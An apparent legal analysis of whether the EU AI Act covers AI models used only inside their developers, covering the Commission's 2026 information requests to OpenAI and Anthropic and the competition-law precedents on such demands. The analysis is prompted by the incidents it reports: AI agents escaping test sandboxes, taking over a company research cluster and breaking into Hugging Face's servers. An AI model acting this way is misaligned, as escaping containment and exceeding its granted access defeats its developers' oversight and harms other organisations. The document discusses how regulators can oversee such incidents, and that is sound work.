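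The Commission can now demand documents about these incidents, but it first has to know that they happened. A company that a model breaks into may notice and complain. But when OpenAI's agents took over the company's own research cluster in July, there was no outside victim, so the AI Office would have had no reason to ask about it without OpenAI's account or a whistleblower.

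## Whether the Act covers models used only inside the company

AI companies are usually the first users of their own models. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) uses the term "internal deployment" for making a model available only within the company's own organisation, whether for a few months or permanently. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 extensively before releasing it. In early 2026, the evaluation group METR found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Some models are never released, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

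Companies also use their models to build better ones. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has improved the company's data centres, chip design and training of Gemini models. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028, and that September it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal. Researchers worry that progress could speed up sharply once AI does most of this work, and that people could lose the ability to check the results. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, considers the law on internal models especially important for this reason. If supervision began only at release, the Commission would see each new model but not the AI that helped to make it.

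California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no such provision, so lawyers have to infer whether it covers internal use, and they disagree. They are working from definitions that the legislators took largely from product law.

### What Article 2 includes and excludes

Article 2 sets the scope of the Act. Some of its paragraphs cover only AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or coding agent, and leave out the models inside them.

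| Provision | Effect | Systems | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Covers providers that place a product on the EU market, wherever they are based | Yes | Yes |
| Article 2(1)(a) | Covers providers that put a product into service in the EU | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Covers deployers (organisations using AI) established or located in the EU | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU | Yes | Not mentioned |
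| Article 2(6) | Excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development | Yes | Yes |
| Article 2(8) | Excludes research, testing and development before the AI reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions | Yes | Yes |

Under the Act, "placing on the market" means a first commercial supply in the EU. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or for the supplier's "own use in the Union". The Act therefore expressly covers a company's own use of a system, but it has no equivalent wording for a model.

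### The case against coverage

A model that never leaves the company has not been "placed on the market" in the ordinary meaning of those words. The legislators knew how to cover a company's own use, because they did so for AI systems, but they left it out of the rules for models.

Other provisions support this reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 97 repeats the exclusion for models used solely for such work at that stage. Under the same recital, the duties of model providers should apply "once" the models are on the market. Since a provider is by definition someone who places a model on the market, a company that has not released a model is arguably not its provider, even if it is the provider of other models.

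Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He added that the law was not written with agents escaping during tests in mind. He may be right about escapes, but legislators did consider some internal dangers. Recital 110 lists models "training other models" among the possible systemic risks, and that happens mostly inside companies. However, mentioning a risk in a recital does not extend the scope of the Act's articles.

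### The case for coverage

Pistillo's more persuasive argument for coverage relies on the Act's rules for AI systems. Employees usually use a model through a coding agent or research assistant, which is an AI system because it gives the model an interface, tools and permission to act. If a company gives that agent to its staff in Dublin, it puts a system into service for its own use in the Union. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models then apply alongside those for systems.

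The last step depends on a recital, and recitals are not binding. The Court of Justice uses them to interpret unclear provisions but does not let them override the articles. The Commission would therefore have to persuade the court that "placing on the market" is unclear enough to interpret using the recital. That seems achievable, since the definition covers supply for "use" as well as for distribution, even when the supply is free of charge.

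Even without the recital, the definition of "placing on the market" might include a company's own use. It requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's deforestation regulation defines that phrase to include use in the company's own business. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it would leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, two terms the legislators presumably meant to distinguish.

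Recital 97 also states that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption implies that the duties cover some internal use, since it would otherwise be unnecessary. The European Commission draws the same inference in its 2025 guidelines, where its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect people's rights.

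The recital also states that the most capable models, those with systemic risk, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations" under the Act because of their potentially serious effects. On a broad reading, "always" means that the exemption for internal processes never applies to these models. On a narrow reading, an obligation is "relevant" only when its usual conditions are met, including placement on the market. The narrow reading makes the sentence almost redundant, which counts against it. But judges may hesitate to base a fine of up to 3% of turnover on the word "always" in a preamble.

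Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it could apply to an internal system with a weak, specialised model but not to one with the company's most powerful model. This would be strange, though Pistillo notes that it might fit the view of the commentators Van Eecke and Regenhardt that the duties for models are a "light" version of those for systems.

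### Models made only for science

Even if the Act covers internal use in general, Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exclusion narrow, so a company cannot rely on it for a general-purpose model that helps its scientists but also summarises contracts for its lawyers. Recital 25 confirms that the Act still applies to other AI systems when researchers use them.

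Recital 109 appears to excuse more companies, including anyone who develops *or uses* a model for scientific research. Pistillo rejects that reading because a recital cannot override Article 2(6), which requires the company to have both developed and used the model for science. The objection is sound, but the same principle limits how far Pistillo's own argument can rely on Recital 97.

It is harder to decide whether research into better AI counts as scientific. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either. Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or full-scale production, and aims to develop a product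 or improve how a company makes it.

If the same distinction applies to AI, training a small model with a hidden flaw to test whether auditors can find the flaw would be scientific research, as would studying a small model's internal computations. Using the company's chips more efficiently, or devising training that fixes weaknesses in its current models, would be product-oriented research.

The comparison is less helpful for large projects. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous, and that EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific without mentioning scale. Purpose is a better guide, but a company can study a new learning method out of curiosity and later use it to train its next product. A powerful model that a commercial developer builds to automate its own AI research would usually fail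 a test of purpose, because the company builds it mainly to have better models to sell.

### Testing, development and the model's lifecycle

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the company places the model on the market or puts the system into service. On Pistillo's reading, internal deployment ends that period, so the Act covers the finished internal agent but not its training.

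Companies train, test and internally use models in overlapping stages. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for internal use and evaluation during the model's late-stage training. An engineer who fixes a bug with such a snapshot and reports the snapshot's mistakes is both using and testing the model.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk run from the start of the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, until the company retires the model. Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission under Article 52 applies once a company learns that a model *will* meet the condition for systemic risk. That wording would have little purpose if the Act never applied to a model before its release. The Code of Practice also commits its signatories to assess risks throughout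 a model's lifecycle, and to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

The lifecycle reading can still conflict with Article 2(8), depending on when the duties become binding. In a modest version, they bind a company only if it releases the model. It must then answer for how it managed the risks from pre-training onwards, and the Commission could fine it for failing to run a test months before the release. This version is easy to defend because Article 2(8) still protects research that does not lead to a release.

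In a more ambitious version, the duties apply from the start of pre-training, whether or not the company later releases the model. The Commission could act before an unsafe test caused harm, which would be far more useful to a supervisor. But Article 2(8) would then exclude very little of the work on the largest models, even though its wording covers "any" research, testing or development activity. The Commission's statement to Soares fits either version. Pistillo warns against confusing when duties begin with which models the Act covers, since the Act can impose duties on a covered model before release without covering every model a company uses internally.

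### When a model escapes from a test

In October a Commission official took a more limited position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why the Commission wants jurisdiction, but it does not establish a legal basis for it. Under Article 2(1), whether the Act applies depends on supply and use, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

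The best support in the text for covering these models may be the exception in Article 2(8) for testing in real-world conditions, since an agent on another company's servers is operating in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data, which fits a planned trial better than an accident. Even if the exception applied, it would only remove an exclusion, and the Commission would still have to show that the model falls within Article 2(1).

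Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, drew a comparison for Soares with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that argument should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. Examining prevention seems the better policy, since the company chooses how strong to make the sandbox. It would also suit Article 55, which is about how companies manage risk.

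By December the Commission may have moved in that direction. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). This theory is promising as applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that played a smaller part in the Hugging Face incident. For the internal model, the Commission would first have to show that Article 55 applied.

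### A model in testing before release

Suppose a company has trained a model that it plans to launch in the EU in two months. Its specialists are trying to make the model help with cyberattacks, and nobody else in the company uses it.

The stronger reading is that Article 2(8) excludes the company's testing during the two months before the launch. The main exception is the notification under Article 52, which the company should send if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. Once launched, the model falls under Article 55, and under the modest version of the lifecycle reading, the company is then answerable for the quality of the earlier tests.

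If the results are so alarming that the company cancels the launch, the duties in Article 55 do not apply. This makes sense if the company also stops using the model, but if hundreds of employees keep using it, the company has avoided supervision of a dangerous model by not releasing it. The case for coverage then depends on what those employees do with the model.

### A research model that the company never releases

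OpenAI's internal model from the Hugging Face incident is an example of a model used only inside the company. Article 2(6) would exclude it from the Act if its only purpose was scientific research, which is doubtful for such a large model at a commercial developer.

Losing that exemption would not bring the model within the Act, because the Commission would still have to show that OpenAI had placed the model on the market. It could rely on the use of an internal system in the Union, or on the word "always" in Recital 97. If only researchers in San Francisco use the model, neither argument is strong, and the Act is better read as not covering it.

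The answer changes if researchers in the company's Paris office use the model every day through a coding agent. The company has then put a system into service in the Union, and Pistillo's argument applies in full. If the model has systemic risk, it becomes slightly better to read the Act as covering it, because the recital's sentence about such models makes the exemption for internal processes hard to rely on. Andrš rightly warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act just because it stays in-house, because coverage can depend on who has access to the model.

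### An internal model that writes code for a product

If an unreleased model writes most of the code for a chat service that millions of Europeans use, the stronger reading is that the Act covers the model. Writing that code is an internal process that contributes directly to a service for others, which is what Recital 97 and the Commission's guidelines describe.

The company would probably dispute that the process is "essential", perhaps by arguing that its engineers could write the code themselves or with an older model. But if "essential" meant that the service would be impossible without the process, almost no internal process would qualify. A better test is whether the service, as the company now provides it, depends on the model's work. Under that test, writing most of the code qualifies, but correcting spelling in the engineers' comments does not. AlphaEvolve's improvements to data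 centres would be a harder case, because customers benefit from them but would still have a service without them.

The company could also object that Recital 97 exempts some internal uses but does not bring the others into the Act, so Article 2(1)(a) still covers only models placed on the market. That objection is weaker here than for a pure research model, because European customers receive the results of the model's work every day. The location of the servers should matter less for the same reason.

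The Act can also cover a model used only inside the company if its use affects people's rights. For example, if the company screens job applicants in Paris with an unreleased model, the screening affects their rights whether or not it contributes to any product.

### A model used only outside the EU

Suppose a company sells several models in the EU but uses its most capable one only in California, to plan experiments and analyse the results. The company is a provider because of the models it sells, but the duties apply to each model separately, so selling one model does not bring the rest within the Act. The stronger reading is that the Act does not cover the internal model.

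Article 2(1)(c) covers AI systems from companies abroad when people use the output in the EU. Pistillo gives the example of a company that runs an AI research system outside the EU and shares its findings with staff inside it. The output would trigger the rules on systems, which currently require little of a research assistant, but probably not the testing and security duties in Article 55. Those duties apply to models, and Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market only if the company makes the system that uses it available on the market or puts that system into service. For a company's own use, putting into service means use in the EU.

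The case that the Act covers an internal model is much stronger if that model helps build the models the company sells in Europe. The European product then depends on the internal model, for example to generate its training data or check it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it uses existing Claude models to develop later ones. As more companies do the same, more of their internal models will be connected to products they sell.

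### Asking questions about an uncovered model

The Commission may be able to investigate some facts about an internal model even if the company has no duty to manage that model's risks. The Commission sends information requests to providers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all providers of released models. To check their compliance, it needs some information about models they have not released.

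Security is the clearest example, since a provider has to protect the weights of its released models. The Commission could reasonably ask whether the agents that took over one of OpenAI's research clusters in July had been able to reach those weights, without first deciding whether the Act covered the model that broke in.

The six-month development plan in a Model Report must also cover any use of other AI to improve the model. If a company reports that an unnamed internal model will do much of this work, questions about that model's reliability are relevant to the released model.

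The Commission would find it harder to justify questions about an internal model for its own sake, such as a request for the results of its biological weapons tests. It could argue that it needs some facts to determine whether the Act applies. Only the company knows whether staff in Dublin have access to a model, or how much of a product's code the model writes. If the Commission could not ask, companies could decide for themselves that their models were outside the Act, and nobody could check. This argument supports a right to ask how a company uses a model, but not necessarily a right to see every test result.

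Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly grant or rule out that power. It lets the Commission evaluate a "general-purpose AI model", but the definition of that term in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. A company therefore has a good argument for refusing access to a model it is still testing, though the argument loses force once staff use the model for ordinary work.

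The Commission cannot fine a company for failing to test an internal model that the Act does not cover, but it can fine the company for giving a misleading answer to a valid information request about that model.

### What a court or new guidance would have to decide

A complete answer would have to settle several points:

- whether a company can "supply" a model to itself, and so place it on the market without a customer
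- whether building a model into an internal system has the effect described in Recital 97, although no article repeats it
- whether "always" in that recital overrides the exemption for internal processes
- what makes an internal process essential to a product or service
- when testing ends and use begins, if staff work with a model during its training
- whether use in the Union depends on the location of the staff, the servers or the effects
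- whether the duty to manage risks from development can bind a company that never releases the model

The Commission could address some of these by revising its guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* records that the Commission published a draft of the current guidelines for consultation in April 2025 and the final version that July, so a revision need not take long. Revised guidelines would be most useful for clarifying vague terms such as "essential". They could, for example, treat a process as essential if the model writes more than a certain share of a product's code, or treat testing as over once a certain number of employees use the model for ordinary work. But guidelines cannot narrow Article 2(8) or add internal models to Article 2(1)(a).

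The Court of Justice could give a binding answer, most likely after a company challenged a fine or another decision by the Commission. The formal proceedings that Bloomberg expects in December or January could eventually lead to such a challenge. The Commission's case would be easier to make if it concerned a released model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the judges might then not need to rule on internal models.

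EU legislators could settle the main question by adding a sentence like California's to the Act. The extra work might be modest for a company such as OpenAI, whose framework under the EU's Code also serves for the California law.

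## The first formal information requests, August 2026

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to developers of general-purpose models. This was the Commission's first use of its new powers over these developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, revealed the requests in an interview Euractiv published two days later, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

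According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they keep those models secure, and asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Sources differ on how separate the two strands were. A Commission spokesman, quoted by MLex, said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of general-purpose models received requests, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models have systemic risk. Mätzler's account reconciles the other two and fits the Act, because every provider has copyright duties but only those with the most capable models have duties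 on testing and security.

Virkkunen did not name any recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Only 21 companies had signed the whole Code of Practice by September, so at least ten recipients had not signed all of it. The Office may have known very little about some of them.

### Security, outside evaluators and monitoring

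Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models and the physical infrastructure around them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

She described the security questions more fully to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to Constantin, they include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This was an obvious question after the Hugging Face incident, but it comes close to the limits of the Commission's authority. Companies use such environments largely for testing before release, which the Act mostly excludes. A company would still find it hard to refuse to answer, because an agent that escapes from a test might reach the weights of models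 already on sale, and the company must protect those weights.

Companies that follow the Code already cover some of this in their Model Reports, and the attached reports by outside evaluators often show what the evaluators advised. It is much harder to see whether the company then fixed a weakness before launch, postponed the fix, or decided that the evaluator was wrong. Of the four questions, the one about recommendations probably reveals the most about how a company makes decisions.

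The Commission can also use the question about monitoring to check a claim companies make in their own defence. OpenAI, for example, thinks monitoring use after release may work better against harmful manipulation than testing a model beforehand. If a company relies on monitoring, the Commission needs to know how much misuse the company detects and how quickly it responds.

The Commission did not send the security questions to every provider. Virkkunen explained that it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This gives companies a good reason to cooperate informally, since they may avoid a formal request. But the Office then has only informal answers from its most cooperative companies, and it is less clear that it can fine a company for misleading it informally.

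### Copyright and the summary of training content

The Commission instead sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the required form about their training data, or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. More than 30 companies were in this position a year after the duties began, which suggests that informal dialogue had worked poorly on copyright. Some may have had a valid excuse, because models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

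The form is the public summary of training content, which even providers of open models have to publish. Authors, publishers and record companies want to know whether a developer has trained a model on their work, so that they can ask for payment or go to court. Developers treat their choice of training data as a trade secret. Recital 107 of the Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, so that rights holders can enforce their rights and companies can keep their trade secrets.

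The Commission turned this compromise into a template in July 2025. How much a company must disclose depends on where the data came from:

| Source of the data | What the provider publishes | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Names of the smaller ones |
| Content licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which types of content | The licensors' names and the terms |
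| Content scraped from the web | Its crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and individual pages or works |
| Data from users | Whether it used any, with a general description of the services involved | The data itself |
| Synthetic data, generated by AI | Whether it used any, and which models on the market generated it | How it generated the data |

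The provider also gives the total amount of data in broad ranges and describes how it respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

A company that scraped five million web domains would have to name 500,000 of them. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site, so its publisher could learn that the company used the site, but not which articles. A poet's small personal website would probably be among the 4.5 million domains the company doesn't have to name. Smaller companies have to name only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer.

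A novelist may be no better off than the poet, because the summary is unlikely to help if the book came from a private collection. If the company used a large public dataset known to contain pirated books, the summary will name the dataset, and the novelist can check it for the book.

Rights holders were unhappy with the summary template from the start. In July 2025 a broad coalition of organisations for authors, performers, publishers and producers called the Commission's measures on general-purpose models, including the template, a missed opportunity to protect their rights. Providers also need not publish the summary until they place a model on the market, when most of its training is finished, so a rights holder who opts out after reading it can affect only later models.

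Developers have a stronger case for keeping some of this information secret than the rest. A list of scraped domains is worth fairly little to a competitor, who can crawl the same websites. A company's methods for filtering data and the proportions in which it mixes sources are worth much more, but the template does not ask for them. Whether licensors' names should stay secret is harder to decide, because they could show competitors which deals to pursue and weaken the company's position in its next negotiation.

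Companies have another reason to keep the list short: a rights holder could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. That risk is real, but it has little to do with trade secrets, and the summary is partly meant to help rights holders enforce their rights.

Many developers had disclosed less than the template requires. Euractiv reports that many had given only cursory information about their training data and some had given none. By contrast, the Swiss institutions behind Apertus, an open model, published a summary of its training data when they released it in September 2025. They had less to lose from disclosure because they had already set out to document their data publicly.

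Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for refusing to answer the Commission than for refusing to publish. Officials must keep companies' secrets, and the technical documentation they can demand must cover where the data came from and how the company selected and cleaned it. The Commission can therefore learn much that the template lets a company keep from the public.

But this may not help the novelist. Under Recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has met its copyright duties, but does not check the training data work by work. It can ask whether a company has a working system for respecting opt-outs. A court would have to decide whether the company infringed a particular book's copyright, and the novelist would have to find the evidence.

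The Commission should find it easier to enforce this duty than the ones on security. If a company has published no summary for a model that needs one, anyone can see the infringement. The Commission can then use Article 93 to ask the company to publish one, whereas it has no such direct route to better protection of the weights. A vague summary is harder to act on, since the Act requires only that the summary be "sufficiently detailed". The Commission would have to show which parts of the template the company had failed to complete properly.

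### Whether companies have to answer a "simple request"

According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term also used in EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. Under those rules, the Commission can ask for information either by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. To compel an answer, the Commission has to adopt a decision, and a company that does not reply then risks a fine and daily penalties.

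Euractiv similarly reports that, under the AI Act, the Commission can issue a new request if a company doesn't answer the first, and that the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer the new one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, however, advises its clients that failing to comply with a request may itself lead to a fine.

Wilson Sonsini is right. Article 91, as reproduced on the European Commission's website along with Article 101, provides for only one kind of information request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows a fine when a provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. Neither article requires a second request or a separate decision. Virkkunen took the same view in June, when she wrote that information requests would become mandatory in August, as Pisonero Hernández reported.

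The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 supports the same conclusion, although it does not use the term "simple request". It refers to a decision when the Commission demands access to a model, so its drafters had the distinction in mind, but it mentions no decision for information requests.

A company that had not replied could still argue that the title was misleading. Article 91 requires the Commission to warn recipients about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not about fines for failing to reply. A lawyer used to competition cases might read "simple request", see a warning only about misleading answers, and conclude that replying was optional. This argument might reduce a fine, but it probably would not prevent one, because the wording of Article 101 is clear. The Commission would still be wise to send a reminder before fining a company.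 Euractiv's two steps may describe how the Commission intends to proceed, even though the Act does not require it to.

Silence would not lead to an immediate fine in any case, because the Commission would first have to open proceedings and hear the company.

The same procedure applies to misleading answers, which may be the more likely problem with large companies. Suppose the Commission asks how long outside evaluators had a model before its release, and the company replies with the date it signed the evaluators' contract, although they received the model three weeks later. Even if the date is accurate, the answer is misleading, and the Commission could fine the company if it was at least negligent.

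The single procedure is simpler for the Commission, but it may leave companies with less protection. In a competition case, a company can go to court to challenge a decision demanding information. It is less clear whether a company could challenge an Article 91 request directly, or would have to refuse, wait for a fine and then challenge the fine.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before it could demand information. According to a report carried by Euronext, Commission officials said at the end of July that both companies had told them about the incidents before announcing them publicly, and that the Commission might "follow up more formally". OpenAI cannot have given much notice of the Hugging Face incident, since it identified its models as the intruders on 20 July and announced this the next day.

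The formal follow-up became public in October. On the 14th, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary, the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin the same day that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she again named no companies.

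The requests about the incidents that Euronews described were probably separate from the August ones, although Virkkunen's summary in Dublin closely matches what she had told Euractiv. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, dates them to October and reports that the Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Virkkunen described the August questions as being about companies' general practices and mentioned no particular victims. The October date comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the August one. Both companies may also have received the August questions, since they develop some of the most advanced models.

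The question about European victims probably has a legal purpose. A Commission official had argued that the Act could apply to a model that escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Proof that the agents had entered a European company's servers would make that argument easier to make, though it would not by itself make the Act apply to an unreleased model.

Sending formal requests gave the Commission two advantages over relying on the voluntary documents. First, it can now fine the companies for leaving out something important. Second, if the formal answers also fall short, it can demand access to the models to evaluate their compliance. It can do this only when the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and voluntary documents do not count as information gathered under that article. According to Mätzler, the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support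 its testing and evaluation of models.

In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement publicly confirmed that both companies had received requests. It also meant that the Commission had not yet opened the formal proceedings that must come before a fine, although the press had been writing about an investigation since October.

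Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. The decision could slip to January, according to Stanciuc's summary of the report. Bloomberg was also the original source for other outlets' reports, including Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), which relied on a Reuters item. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found an infringement, and it could still send the companies questions afterwards.

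## What EU courts have let investigators demand from companies

The Commission's powers over AI models took effect only four months ago, and no EU court appears to have ruled on them. The best guide to what an AI company would have to hand over is a group of older competition cases in which companies asked judges to strike down a Commission demand or stop the Commission from obtaining a document.

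Most of these cases arose under Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission investigates cartels and abuses of market power. The regulation lets the Commission request "all necessary information", and Article 91 of the AI Act has a similar necessity test for anything beyond a provider's standard documentation. General principles of EU law, such as proportionality and the right to a defence, apply to both. But none of the rulings involved an AI model, so any conclusion about AI companies is an inference. The Commission's role also differs, because in competition cases it pursues a suspected infringement, while the AI Office also supervises companies it doesn't suspect of anything.

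### How precisely the Commission must explain itself

In 2011 the Commission ordered HeidelbergCement, a German building-materials group, and several other cement producers to answer a questionnaire. It was 94 pages long, according to Willkie's *The Court of Justice annuls a request for information* (2016), and covered ten years of business in 12 member states. The Commission suspected the companies of restricting imports, sharing out markets and coordinating prices. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, upheld the demand, but the Court of Justice annulled it in *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the leading judgment.

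The Commission lost because the Court found its reasons for requesting the information "excessively succinct, vague and generic", according to Lexgo's *Court of Justice annulled Commission's requests for information in cement cartel case*. The companies and the judges could hardly tell whether the Commission needed the information. The precision required depends partly on how far an investigation has progressed, according to Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*. The Commission had been investigating the cement companies for more than two years, so it knew enough to describe its suspicions properly.

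The Court did not have to decide whether the questions were too burdensome or would have made the companies incriminate themselves. Both issues came up in a parallel appeal, *Buzzi Unicem SpA v European Commission*, in which Advocate General Wahl (2015) gave the judges an advisory opinion before they ruled.

The companies gained little from winning. The Commission had already closed the investigation in July 2015 without a decision against any of them, as White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests* notes. A court challenge does not automatically suspend a request, so a company usually has to answer before the court rules.

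An AI provider could probably use this ruling to challenge a request for everything about the safety of its models if the only reason given was checking compliance with Article 55. The Commission could reasonably keep its reasons short in August 2026, when it was sending general questions to many companies. But it already knows much more about the Hugging Face incident, so it should tell OpenAI which decisions or failures it is investigating.

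The cement companies were challenging binding decisions, whereas the AI Office sent its August questions as "simple requests". This difference may not matter much, since Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) predicted that the rulings would also restrain requests sent by ordinary letter.

### How much work a company has to do

The Commission suspected Qualcomm, an American chipmaker, of selling some 3G chips below cost to drive out a smaller rival, Icera. In 2017, after setting out its objections and hearing the company's defence, it ordered Qualcomm to supply more information. Qualcomm complained that the questions went beyond the original case, took an enormous amount of work to answer and made it help build the case against itself.

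The Court of Justice rejected these arguments in January 2021, in *Qualcomm v Commission* (C-466/19 P). A heavy workload can be proportionate if the Commission needs the information to investigate a complex infringement. The Commission can also keep asking questions after it has stated its objections, for instance to check claims in the company's defence. By the time of the judgment, the Commission had fined Qualcomm €242 million.

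If the same reasoning applies under the AI Act, a developer could not refuse a request just because answering would occupy its engineers for weeks. The Commission could probably make a company assemble the test results for one model, even if they were scattered among several teams. It would have more trouble justifying a request for the results of every experimental model the company had ever trained, because it would have to explain why it needed them all.

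Qualcomm had to answer the information request even though it is based in San Diego. Such requests can therefore reach records in California, although inspections cannot.

EU courts have also expected companies to take care to preserve evidence once they receive an information request. This would help the AI Office, which has no express power to order a model provider to keep its records. If OpenAI deleted relevant training logs after receiving questions about an incident, it would struggle to argue that it could no longer answer.

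### Searching managers' documents by keyword

The most useful precedent for internal emails concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook. In May 2020, while investigating Facebook's use of data and its Marketplace service, the Commission demanded internal documents that contained certain search terms. The demand covered documents handled by three managers, and Meta risked a fine of €8 million a day for not complying, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission* (2023). Some terms were very common phrases, such as "big question", "for free" and "shut down".

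Meta argued that such terms would inevitably bring in many irrelevant documents, some of them private. In October 2020, before the full hearing, the General Court ruled partly in Meta's favour. The Commission then changed its demand so that documents with sensitive personal data would go into a "virtual data room". A limited number of officials could examine them with Meta's lawyers present, and only documents the officials selected as relevant would go on the case file.

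In May 2023 the General Court dismissed both of Meta's actions (T-451/20 and T-452/20). These were the first cases in which the court examined either search terms or a virtual data room under Regulation 1/2003 (CDE Almería, *The EU General Court rejects Meta’s appeal*, 2023). Meta said it had handed over more than a million documents since 2019 (Reuters, *EU court rejects Meta challenge against EU antitrust requests for information*).

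The General Court also declined to judge whether the search terms as a whole were necessary, and Meta made this one of its grounds of appeal in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). A company that wants to resist a keyword search therefore has to challenge particular terms, not just the size of the whole search.

In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss both of Meta's appeals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), he thinks the Commission must state what it is investigating and which infringement it suspects, but need not show in advance that each document is relevant. In his view, it can also request documents that mix personal and business information without using a data room, as long as they contain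 nothing sensitive. The opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled yet.

Much of the evidence about an AI company's decisions is in messages between researchers and managers. If the Court follows the opinion, the Commission could probably ask for the messages of a few named people over a few months that contain terms such as "sandbox" or "message board". Those terms are much more specific than "for free". A search of every employee's messages would be much harder to defend, since in the Meta case the Commission limited its demand to three managers.

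### Questions a company may refuse to answer

Companies have no general right to silence in competition investigations, but the Commission cannot make them confess. The Court of Justice set this rule in 1989 in *Orkem v Commission* (374/87), a case about a French chemicals company suspected of joining a plastics cartel. Orkem had to answer factual questions, such as who had attended certain meetings, and hand over existing documents even if they would help to prove its guilt. It did not have to answer questions about the purpose of the measures under investigation where doing so would have meant admitting to price fixing.

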